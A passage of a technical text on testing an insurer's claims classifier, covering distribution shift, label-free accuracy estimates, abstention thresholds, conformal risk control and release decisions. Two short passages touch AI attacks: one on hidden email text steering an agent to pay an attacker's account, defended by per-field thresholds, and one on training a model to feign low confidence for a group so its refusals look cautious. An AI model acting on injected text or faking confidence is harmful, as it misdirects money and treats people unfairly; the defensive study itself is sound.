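During a trial run in which staff still make every decision, the insurer can compare incoming claims that nobody has labeled yet with its test claims. A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test claims and 250 of 1,000 incoming claims have low confidence scores. If the true shares were equal, a gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so the claims have probably changed.

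The tester can run the same test on other features, such as the amount claimed or the number of pages. But 40 independent tests at the 5% level have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. One alternative is to train a second model to tell test claims from field claims. Without a shift, it can do no better than chance. On 1,000 new claims, half from each source, an accuracy above about 52.6% is evidence of a shift at the 5% level. The features the second model relies on also indicate what has changed.

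A significant difference need not be harmful. With 100,000 claims in each sample, a rise in the low-confidence share from 20% to 20.5% would be just as significant as the rise to 25% in the smaller samples, but it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the model's error rate. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers often watch for such changes because labels arrive late, even though the changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. A shift detected before or after release is therefore a reason to investigate.

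### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate accuracy on field data directly. The simplest, average confidence, uses the mean confidence score as the estimate. It is right only if the scores are still calibrated on the field data, or at least if overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's error rate on unlabelled data and doesn't need calibrated scores. On labelled data, the tester finds a threshold t such that the share of cases scoring below t equals the error rate. If the insurer's model makes 80 errors on 1,000 labelled claims, t lies just above the 80th-lowest score, say at 0.62. If 150 of 1,000 field claims then score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 15%. Some of the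 80 labelled claims below t will be correct, and an equal number of errors will lie above t. The method assumes that these two groups will still be equal in size in the field. In experiments on several image collections, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Importance weighting instead reweights the labelled test cases to match the field, as in the cat-and-dog example. The insurer's model errs on 1% of high-confidence claims, which make up 80% of the test set, and on 36% of the low-confidence ones. Suppose the low-confidence share rises from 20% to 40% in the field. Each low-confidence test claim then gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each high-confidence one gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The estimated error rate moves from 8% to

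0.75 × 0.8 × 1% + 2 × 0.2 × 36% = 15%.

This is correct if the error rate within each group has stayed the same. The insurer's customers wouldn't notice this shift, because the model still errs on only 1% of the claims it decides, though it now decides 60% of all claims instead of 80%.

These methods treat all classes alike, which is a problem when some classes are rare. A model trained mostly on valid claims tends to be overconfident when it pays a claim and underconfident when it refuses one, so one threshold can't suit both decisions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class. It also averages several estimators, including some that use other scores, such as entropy. At the seven outside institutions, its estimate of the skin-lesion classifier's accuracy was off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for ATC and 20.8 for average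 confidence.

Even an error of 3.9 points is too large to check a limit of 2%. MOVAL's estimates of quantities other than accuracy were also much worse. Across three classification tasks, it was off by 3.1 points for accuracy but by 24.1 points for precision, which for the insurer would be the share of refusals that are justified. The researchers chose a different combination of estimators for each task and quantity, and a new user may not know which to choose.

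An outside model can add information that the tested model lacks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the tested classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, then measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. The average estimation error was 6.53 points, barely below the 6.72 points of the best method without an outside model.

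### Why average confidence overstates performance

Another weakness of average confidence is that it measures a model against the labels most favourable to it. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically. The estimated error rate, one minus the mean confidence, equals the distance between the model's probabilities and its own decisions. No other set of labels could be closer to those probabilities, because the model always chooses the most probable class.

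Suppose an insurer should refuse 20% of claims, but its model refuses only 5%. At least 15% of the model's decisions must then be wrong. If its mean confidence is 97%, however, the estimated error rate is only 3%. In general, the true error rate is at least as large as the mismatch between the predicted and true class proportions, but mean confidence doesn't reflect this mismatch. Mean confidence therefore overstates accuracy whenever the estimated error rate is smaller than the mismatch. In other cases it may understate accuracy, because the model may be underconfident.

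Zang and colleagues tested methods for estimating a detector's error rate on 71 radar recordings of the sea off Yantai in China, made over three days with waves of varying strength. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested each on the other 70. They averaged the estimation errors so that recordings with high true error rates counted as much as the many with low ones. For the task of telling targets from waves, average confidence was off by 32.2 points, importance weighting by 32.0 and ATC by 27.1. All of them were least accurate where the detector was failing badly, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

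Their own method measures the distance to the class proportions in the training data instead, and its best version was off by only 2.2 points. It assumes that those proportions haven't changed, which suits a radar that tracks the same buoys for days but not an insurer. If the share of claims to refuse fell from 20% to 5%, the method would estimate a 15% error rate for a model that decided every claim correctly and with full confidence.

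### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Now suppose that the insurer's low-confidence share stays at 20%, but errors among high-confidence claims rise from 1% to 10%. This could happen if the insurer stopped covering stolen bicycles, which made up about 9% of those claims, and the model went on paying for them. The true error rate is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 36% ≈ 15%.

The claims and scores look the same as before, so average confidence, ATC and importance weighting all still give 8%. A two-sample test on the claims also detects no change. This shift is the more dangerous of the two because the model still decides 80% of the claims alone and now reaches five times the 2% limit.

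Unlabelled claims cannot show whether the true error rate is 8% or 15%, because the data is the same in both cases. Any method must therefore give the same estimate in both and be wrong by at least 3.5 points in one of them, however many unlabelled claims it uses. In general, unlabelled data cannot identify a model's accuracy if the relation between inputs and labels may change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for methods that output a set of possible answers, whose coverage guarantees can fail in the same way.

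An assumption that links the old data to the new makes estimation possible. If the correct label for each input hasn't changed, the tester can use importance weighting on the inputs, provided the test set contains every kind of input found in the field. If only the class proportions have changed, the tester can estimate the new proportions and reweight by class. But the insurer can't verify either assumption from unlabelled claims, and has to know, for example, whether anyone has changed the policy.

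### A small labelled sample from the field

A few labels can distinguish the two situations. The insurer draws 100 field claims at random from those the model would decide alone, and its assessors decide them independently. If the model's error rate on such claims is still 1%, the chance of four or more errors is below 2%. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance of fewer than four is below 1%. Four errors is therefore a good alarm threshold. Even a clean result wouldn't prove that the model still meets the 2% limit, because 100 claims are too few.

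To estimate the error rate on all claims, the insurer can correct the label-free estimate. Suppose it labels 200 claims drawn at random from all incoming claims. The scores predict an error rate of 8% for these claims, but the assessors find 15%. The insurer adds the seven-point difference to the label-free estimate for the whole field sample. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, however misleading the scores have become. Here the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 2.5 for counting the errors among the 200 claims, so nearly all the information comes from the labels.

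Labels that arrive by themselves cannot replace a random sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, who can attend medical appointments more easily and are therefore more likely to have labelled data. The paper uses recorded features to estimate each person's chance of having a label, then weights the data accordingly. The insurer's complaints file would be harder to correct. Customers complain about wrongful refusals but rarely about wrongful payments, so the chance of a label depends on the error itself as well as on recorded features.

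### A changed population or broken data

When a test finds a shift, the insurer needs to know whether its customers have changed or its software is damaging the data. If many claims suddenly have only one page, customers may be sending fewer pages, or an update to the scanning software may be dropping the second page. The insurer may need to retrain the model in the first case and repair the software in the second.

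Leest and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel their subscriptions. Recorded listening time can fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will cancel. It can also fall because the software fails to match users with their listening records and enters zeros, in which case cancellations stay the same. The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that takes both missed cancellations and false alarms into account. The average errors were:

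| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching fails for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats every shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels, in effect treating every shift as a fault in the data. Each method worked only when the shift had the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

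Their remedy, counterfactual model testing, reproduces each cause separately on old, labelled data:

1. Engineers compare the software's own records from the two periods, such as how often the matching failed or how old the stored data was.
2. They introduce the same faults into the old data at the current rate. The insurer would delete the second page from the same share of its labelled claims.
3. They reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only features that the faults don't affect.
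4. They run the model on the result and count its errors against the known labels.

Repeating the test with one fault removed shows how much fixing that fault would improve the results. In a simulated twelve-week run of the streaming example, profile matching failed for many users in week 6, but fixing this would have improved the results only a little. Correcting a changed code for payment methods would have improved them the most.

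With missing data in the streaming example, the method's accuracy estimate was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, specified for the method which ones were present, so real faults will probably be harder to handle. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The introduced faults did not cause this drop, and its cause remains unknown. The true labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator who relied on the estimate would have learned of the drop more than a month late.

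## Setting a threshold below which the model does not answer

Researchers call the insurer's plan selective prediction. The model decides the claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to staff. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as choosing a threshold that lets the system answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among those cases within the limit.

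If an insurer runs the model on labelled claims and picks the most lenient threshold at which at most 2% of its decisions are wrong, the error rate in that sample is weak evidence of the true rate, because the threshold was chosen to keep the sample rate at or below 2%. Suppose a threshold lets 600 claims through and its true selective risk is 2.5%. The sample would still contain 12 or fewer errors about 26% of the time, and the insurer would accept the threshold. Trying dozens of thresholds gives the insurer more chances to accept one that met the limit by luck. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a bound on the gap between observed and true selective risk, but the bound holds only for a threshold fixed in advance.

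Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that even a rule with a small safety margin can exceed its error limit. For a limit of 20%, the rule picks the most lenient threshold at which the number of errors is at least one less than 20% of the number of answered cases. On a distribution they constructed, this rule gives an error rate of 20.8% with 25 calibration cases. The excess is small, but it is an average over all possible calibration samples, and a single sample can lead to a much worse threshold.

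### The least a system must decline

Some limits are out of reach at any useful threshold, and the insurer can find this out before it searches. Let μ be the model's error rate on all cases, α the limit for answered cases and p the share it answers. Wrong answers can make up at most αp of all cases. The declined cases make up 1 − p, and at worst the model would have been wrong on every one of them. Therefore

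μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calls this the abstention floor. For the insurer it is (0.08 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or 6.1%. A model with perfect ranking would decline 61 of 1,000 claims, all of which it would have gotten wrong, and make 19 errors on the other 939, an error rate of about 2%.

The insurer's model declines 200 of 1,000 claims (20%), including 128 it would have decided correctly. Part of the gap between 20% and the floor comes from a cautious threshold, which gives a selective risk of 1%, half the limit. But if the scores don't separate errors from correct decisions among the declined claims, using the full 2% would let the model answer only about 24 more claims, and it would still decline almost 18%. The remaining gap of more than 11 points comes from imperfect ranking.

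Better scores can close that gap, but only a better model can lower the floor. Kotte gives the example of language models that mark names in news articles, with a 10% limit on average loss. A model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 42%, so it would have to decline at least 35.6% of the texts. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24% and would have to decline at least 15.6%.

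The formula gives too low a floor when outputs can be partly wrong. Suppose the limit is errors in 5% of fields, and a model copies ten fields from every form and always gets one wrong. The formula gives a floor of 5.3%, but declining some forms doesn't lower the error rate, because every form has the same loss of 10%. Kotte therefore replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest possible loss, which is 0.1 here, and the floor rises to 100%.

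### A threshold search with a guarantee

A search can try many thresholds and still keep the chance of approving a bad one at 5%, if it tests them in a fixed order:

1. The insurer fixes a list of candidate thresholds and sorts them from strict to lenient.
2. It draws a calibration set at random from its operating domain. Nobody may have used these claims to train the model or fit its scores.
3. At the strictest threshold, it counts the answered claims and the errors among them, then calculates the exact 95% bound on the selective risk.
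4. If the bound is at most 2%, the threshold passes and the insurer moves on to the next one.
5. At the first failure the search stops, and the insurer uses the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the model decides nothing alone.

With 1,500 invented calibration claims, the search might go like this:

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
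| 0.99 | 600 | 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 900 | 5 | 0.56% | 1.16% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 1,050 | 8 | 0.76% | 1.37% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 12 | 1.00% | 1.62% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 1,275 | 20 | 1.57% | 2.27% | Fail, stop |
| 0.80 | – | – | – | – | Not tested |

The insurer sets the threshold at 0.90. It rejects 0.85 even though the observed error rate there is below 2%.

The order matters because the search must approve each threshold before it can move to the next. It can therefore approve a threshold whose true selective risk is above 2% only if it approves the first such threshold on the list. Which threshold that is doesn't depend on the errors in the calibration set, so the ordinary bound for a fixed threshold applies, and the chance that it passes is at most 5%. The chance that the search approves any threshold with a risk above 2% is therefore also at most 5%, whether the list has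 six thresholds or 200. Kotte's proof also shows that this bound holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

Without a fixed order, the insurer would have to divide the 5% among the candidate thresholds. With 200 thresholds, each would need 411 answered claims without an error to pass, compared with 149 in the ordered search.

The drawback is that the search ends as soon as one threshold fails, even if it fails by chance. This is most likely at the strictest thresholds, where the model answers the fewest claims. A threshold with fewer than 149 answered claims can't pass at all, so the insurer should start with one at which the model answers several hundred. The separate release test on new claims is still worthwhile because it can reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as calibration claims accidentally included in the training data.

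### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction methods also use a calibration set to choose a threshold, but they give a different guarantee. In the basic form, split conformal prediction, the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the insurer wants sets that contain the right decision 80% of the time and has nine labelled claims. For each, it takes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right decision. Sorted, these nonconformity scores are

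0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90.

With n claims and a target of 1 − α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is position 8, so the cutoff is 0.55. For a new claim, the set contains every decision whose score is at most 0.55, meaning every decision with a probability of at least 45%:

| Pay | Refuse | Ask for documents | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
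| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Pay |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Pay or refuse |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Empty |

The method relies on the assumption that the claims are exchangeable, meaning that the new claim could swap places with any of the nine without changing their joint distribution. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set contains the right decision if the score is among the eight lowest, which has probability 8/10. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though the sets will be larger.

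This guarantee holds only on average over all claims. An insurer might let the model decide a claim whenever the set contains a single decision, but the errors could be concentrated in those claims. If 90% of 1,000 sets contain the correct decision, 100 do not. If 600 of the 1,000 sets contain a single decision and all 100 misses are among them, the model is wrong on 16.7% of the claims it decides.

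### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the idea from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains that the original version requires a loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. The number of wrong decisions among all claims has this property, since a more lenient threshold can add wrong decisions but never remove any. The rule is to choose the most lenient threshold at which

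(wrong decisions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,500 calibration claims and a limit of 2%, this rule permits 29 wrong decisions, so it would accept the threshold of 0.85 that the ordered search rejected. The rule limits wrong decisions as a share of all claims, including those that go to staff. If the model decides half the claims, wrong decisions on 2% of all claims amount to a 4% error rate among the model's decisions.

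*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applied conformal risk control to a language model that writes programs. Wrong submissions fell from 11.8% to 4.8% of all problems. But the model submitted an answer to only about 59% of the problems, so 8.1% of its submissions were wrong.

Selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered, because each additional correct answer lowers it and each additional wrong one raises it. Angelopoulos proves that the rule can still work if the threshold is stable, meaning that removing one calibration case hardly moves it. In an experiment with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the necessary correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from just below the target to just above it. However, Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling, and nobody has proved that this estimate is always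 large enough.

Wang and colleagues do give a proof. They start from a threshold that a separate sample has shown to be safe and loosen it by a limited number of cases. On a set of common-sense questions with a 20% limit on the error rate, one model answered 77.5% of the questions and got 7.8% of those wrong. It could have answered nearly all of them with an error rate of 16%, so getting the proof meant giving up many answers. Learn-then-Test searches, which include the ordered search, answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons.

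The three guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Sets that miss the truth, as a share of all cases | On average over calibration samples |
| Conformal risk control, original version | Wrong answers, as a share of all cases | On average over calibration samples |
| Ordered threshold search | Wrong answers, as a share of answered cases | With 95% confidence for the chosen threshold |

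A guarantee that holds on average across calibration samples allows some samples to produce thresholds that exceed the limit, as long as others stay far enough below it. The insurer will use only one threshold, so it needs the third guarantee. Even that guarantee holds only on average over the claims the model decides.

### How often the search succeeds

Kotte ran the ordered search on six open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They marked names in texts, extracted data into a fixed format, answered questions and took multiple-choice exams. With six confidence scores and limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, this gave 716 configurations, each tested at 90% confidence. The search found an acceptable threshold in only a small share of them:

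| Bound on the risk | Configurations certified |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the observed variance | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting, which tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets on low losses | 80 (11.2%) |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its limit on the test data. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five different data splits, one configuration exceeded its limit, out of several hundred certified under each bound.

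The main obstacle was the models' error rate. Most of the successes came from tasks like data extraction, which had a loss that averaged 3% and varied little. On one set of search-engine questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, and no threshold passed even at the 20% limit. Combining several confidence scores improved the ranking slightly but never produced a certificate where the best single score had failed to.

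At looser limits, the choice of bound changes. With a limit of 40%, Hoeffding's inequality certified 57 of 179 configurations, compared with 55 for the betting bound and 48 for Bernstein. Kotte attributes Bernstein's lower count to a fixed penalty in its formula, which outweighs the bound's advantage when losses vary a lot. The insurer can use the exact binomial bound instead.

### When the new cases are different

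All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. The models exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers.

This result exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar data, because every new dataset was also very hard. The models' loss on these datasets was 40% to 84%, so even with a perfect ranking they would have had to decline at least 33% of cases on the easiest dataset and 82% on the hardest. An insurer that expands into a neighbouring region would probably face a much smaller change.

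Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each case, and the limit again failed in 14 of 16 transfers at every setting. This is weak evidence against adaptation, because the update as printed lowers the threshold after an error, which lets more answers through when it should let fewer through. If the experiments used this formula, they didn't test a sensible version of the method.

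A third approach kept within the limit in all 16 transfers. It continuously tracks the evidence for each threshold and abstains when that evidence is insufficient. On easier data it answered 65% to 97% of cases. But it needs the correct label for every case, including the ones it declined. Kotte proves that if a system learns only about the cases it answers, and the data can change in any way, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the limit. The insurer instead gets labels only for the claims the model declines, because its staff label those and nobody checks the model's own decisions. It would have to pay for the missing labels, and checking every claim would cancel the savings from automation.

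### Certified thresholds under shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to keep thresholds reliable without new labels. They worked with small language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. They split each calibration set in half. They used the first half to train a score that predicts errors from signals such as the gap between the two highest probabilities and the number of options, and to get the candidate thresholds. They used the second half for the ordered search.

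Their system, SHIFT-JEV, keeps one threshold for familiar inputs and a stricter one for inputs that look unfamiliar. The guarantee holds only if the calibration and test data for a given kind of input are exchangeable. For new kinds of shift, the researchers could only count failures. They used nine changed datasets, with more options, different class frequencies or reworded labels, and trained each model three times, which gave 27 tests per model. With a limit of 10%, the results were:

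| Method | Tests over the limit, 0.6B model | Tests over the limit, 4B model | Average share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, answering if the set has one option | 14 | 9 | 54%, 74% |
| Highest probability, ordered search | 15 | 5 | 43%, 56% |
| Learned score, ordered search | 5 | 3 | 38%, 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 6 | 33%, 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for all inputs | 3 | 2 | 33%, 53% |

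Most of the benefit came from the learned score, and sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar added little. Applying the stricter threshold to every input led to the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the 5% limit, but mainly because it answered almost nothing. In most runs, the search found no threshold that passed. In one run, the search stopped when the strictest candidate failed, although later candidates would have passed. An insurer with a 2% limit would need far more calibration data than the few hundred cases used here.

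Abstention also can't help when the model is confidently wrong. On the two datasets with the most options, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, SHIFT-JEV still answered about 60% of the time.

### Separate limits for separate risks

A limit on the average can also hide a rare but serious kind of error. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language model agents that act by filling in the fields of a command. An agent that pays an invoice fills in an amount and an account, and hidden text in an email may cause it to enter an attacker's account. Outside text should never determine where money goes, though it may legitimately affect the body of a message.

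If fields of one type make up a share s of all fields, an overall limit α allows an error rate of up to α/s in that type. Recipients and accounts made up about 12% of the fields in the experiments, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of them to be wrong. On one benchmark the overall error rate was 2.9%, yet the system let through every recipient or account that an attacker had changed. If storm claims are 5% of the insurer's automatic decisions, an overall limit of 2% would allow 40% of the storm decisions to be wrong.

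Rahman and colleagues give each type of field its own threshold and error limit, α. They use conformal risk control, so each type needs enough calibration data. Even if none of the n calibration fields has an error, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 fields. Recipients and accounts had at least 145 per model. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22, so the researchers pooled them with other high-risk fields. The guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, not to credentials separately.

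The guarantee again assumes exchangeability, or recalibration with labels from the new conditions. Without recalibration, the thresholds stayed within a 2% limit in all eight tests with new attacks or models, while a single conformal threshold did so in only 57.5%. Most of this success came from treating the types separately, since fixed thresholds for each type, without conformal correction, did just as well in those tests. The correction helped after recalibration, raising the share of tests within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

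The agents completed fewer tasks with this protection. Without any defence, they completed 35.1%. With the separate thresholds, they completed 9.9% if the system rejected every suspicious command, or 25.2% if it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. The system also blocked or changed 30.6% of the harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues estimated these figures from recorded runs, so an agent that could try again after a rejection might complete more tasks.

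### What abstention costs

If an assessor needs 15 minutes per claim, the 200 claims that the insurer's model declines out of every 1,000 take 50 hours of work. With perfect ranking, the model would decline only 61 claims, which would take about 15 hours, so better confidence scores could save up to 35 hours. Staff also make mistakes, and the declined claims are the harder ones. If staff err on 5% of them, the insurer gets 1.8% of all claims wrong, including the model's errors. If staff are overworked and err on 20%, the insurer gets 4.8% wrong.

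The model should decide a claim if its chance of being wrong on that claim is below the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs €10 and a wrong decision €500, this ratio is 2%. Kotte recommends setting the limit to this ratio, but an insurer that applies it to the average chance of error across claims will automate too much. An average of 2% can include claims with a 20% chance of error, where a €10 review would avoid an expected loss of €100.

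The insurer also requires the model to decide a minimum share of claims. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to guarantee such a minimum together with a limit on errors when the mix of inputs changes. Measuring the error rate requires labelled data, but the share of answers can be checked on unlabelled cases from the new setting. The method could certify both in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when the exact change in the mix was known, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change. None of these certificates was wrong, but in practice the method will mostly refuse to certify.

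If the mix hasn't changed, the problem is much easier. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers the error rate, the share of answers and the system's overall usefulness in a single guarantee. The insurer can check its 60% minimum for the share of claims answered by counting. At the chosen threshold, the model answered 1,200 of the 1,500 calibration claims, and the 95% lower bound on that share is about 78%.

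Abstention can also treat groups of customers unequally. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are handwritten:

| | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 950 | 50 |
| Declined | 170 (18%) | 30 (60%) |
| Decided by the model | 780 | 20 |
| Errors among these | 5 (0.6%) | 3 (15%) |

The overall figures are still 20% declined and 1% wrong, but customers who write by hand wait for staff more often and get worse decisions when the model answers. A stricter threshold for handwritten claims would reduce these errors but make more of these customers wait. Only a model that reads handwriting better, or scores that rank these claims better, could reduce both errors and waiting. Until then, the insurer could send all handwritten claims to staff and process them first.

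An operator could also cause such differences on purpose. Rabanser shows that someone can train a model to report falsely low confidence for a chosen group while its accuracy stays high, so that refusals to serve the group look like caution. The proposed defence combines calibration checks with a cryptographic proof that the operator ran the model it claims to have run. The insurer can do a simple calibration check, because its staff label the declined claims anyway. If the model gave a group's claims 70% confidence but would have decided 95% of them correctly, its confidence for that group was too low.

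## Deciding on release, retesting and monitoring

The insurer now tests the model on new claims, using the threshold of 0.90 from the threshold search, to decide whether to release it. With 600 decisions, the model passes if it makes at most 6 errors. With 19 or more errors, the lower 95% bound on the error rate is above 2%, and the insurer should refuse the model. A count from 7 to 18 is inconclusive, so the insurer can test further, choose a stricter threshold or narrow the operating domain. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) builds a similar rule into the release process for language model applications, with the outcomes promote, hold and roll back.

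### The decision record

The insurer expects an error rate of about 1%, so it tests 1,500 decisions instead of 600. It writes down the criteria before anyone sees the results. The completed record might be:

| Criterion | Result | 95% bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of the model's decisions are wrong | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | At most 1.54% | Met |
| The model decides at least 60% of claims | 1,500 of 1,880 (79.8%) | At least 78% | Met |
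| No group named in advance has an error rate clearly above 2% | Handwritten: 5 of 40 wrong (12.5%) | At least 5.1% | Staff decide handwritten claims |
| The model copes with blurred scans | 26 of 650 wrong at blur strength 3, in an earlier test | At least 2.8% | Staff decide scans blurrier than strength 1, also during this test |
| Two assessors decide each test claim without seeing the model's answer | Done for all 1,500 | – | Met |
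| Nobody has used the test claims before | First test of the first version | – | Met |

> The decision is to release the model in stages for typed claims with sharp scans, at a threshold of 0.90. The approval covers this model version and the current policy wording and scanning software, and lapses if any of them changes.

Excluding handwritten claims leaves 10 errors in 1,460 decisions, which would give a bound of 1.16%. That bound is valid only if the insurer planned the exclusion before the test, since removing a group because it did badly makes the rest look too good. A safer bound comes from dividing the overall bound of 1.54% by 0.973, the share of decisions that involve typed claims. Wrong decisions on typed claims can't outnumber all wrong decisions, so the error rate on typed claims is at most about 1.6%. With handwritten claims excluded, the model still decides about 78% of all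 claims.

### How honest tests approve bad models

Suppose the developers submit a new version each time one fails, and each is tested on fresh claims. If every version has an error rate of exactly 2% or just above, each has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with 14 versions it is more than half.

Checking one version repeatedly has a similar effect. Suppose the insurer calculates the exact bound after 149, 236, 313 and 386 decisions, and approves the model the first time the bound is below 2%. To pass these checks, the model can make at most zero, one, two and three errors, respectively. A model with a 2% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing any single check, but a 10.7% chance of passing at least one of the four. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove that false approval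 eventually becomes certain if the chance of a misleading result doesn't shrink fast enough from one check to the next.

Reusing the test claims adds a different problem, because developers learn from each result. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the extreme case, where a version behaves correctly on every stored test case and wrongly on everything else. Fresh claims prevent this, but reducing the 40% requires a stricter test for each version.

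If the insurer knows it will test at most ten versions, it can allow each a 0.5% chance of wrong approval. With 1,500 decisions, a version can then make at most 16 errors and still pass, instead of 20. A good version with a 1% error rate passes about two-thirds of the time, down from 92%.

If nobody knows how many versions will follow, the allowances can shrink so that they never add up to more than 5%. Sun and colleagues give update r the share 6/(π²r²) of the total. For the insurer, that is 3.04% for the first version, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. They tested this on AI systems that analyse drug studies and product experiments, where at most 5% of true null hypotheses should be rejected. Without validation, updates raised the false positive rate to 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other. With validation, the rate stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and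 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. Their method needs simulated data with known answers, whereas the insurer has to pay for new labels each time. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops corrections for developers who can't get fresh data for every version.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor is also risky. If each update is allowed to be 0.3 percentage points worse than the last, five updates can add 1.5 points to the error rate. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem under the name "bio-creep" and compares candidates with all previously approved models. The insurer's fixed limit of 2% is also meant to prevent this gradual increase.

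### Evidence that stays valid at every look

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every case and stop at any time. One way to build it is to bet against the hypothesis that the model is unacceptable, here that it errs on at least 2% of its decisions. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each labelled decision, the tester multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(0.02 − y),

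where y is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. The size of the bet, λ, must be fixed before the label is known. Kotte's betting bound uses the same formula with λ at most 0.5. At λ = 0.5, a correct decision multiplies the wealth by 1.01 and a wrong one by 0.51:

| Decision | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1.01 | 1.010 |
| 2 | Right | 1.01 | 1.020 |
| 3 | Right | 1.01 | 1.030 |
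| 4 | Wrong | 0.51 | 0.525 |
| 5 | Right | 1.01 | 0.531 |
| 6 | Right | 1.01 | 0.536 |

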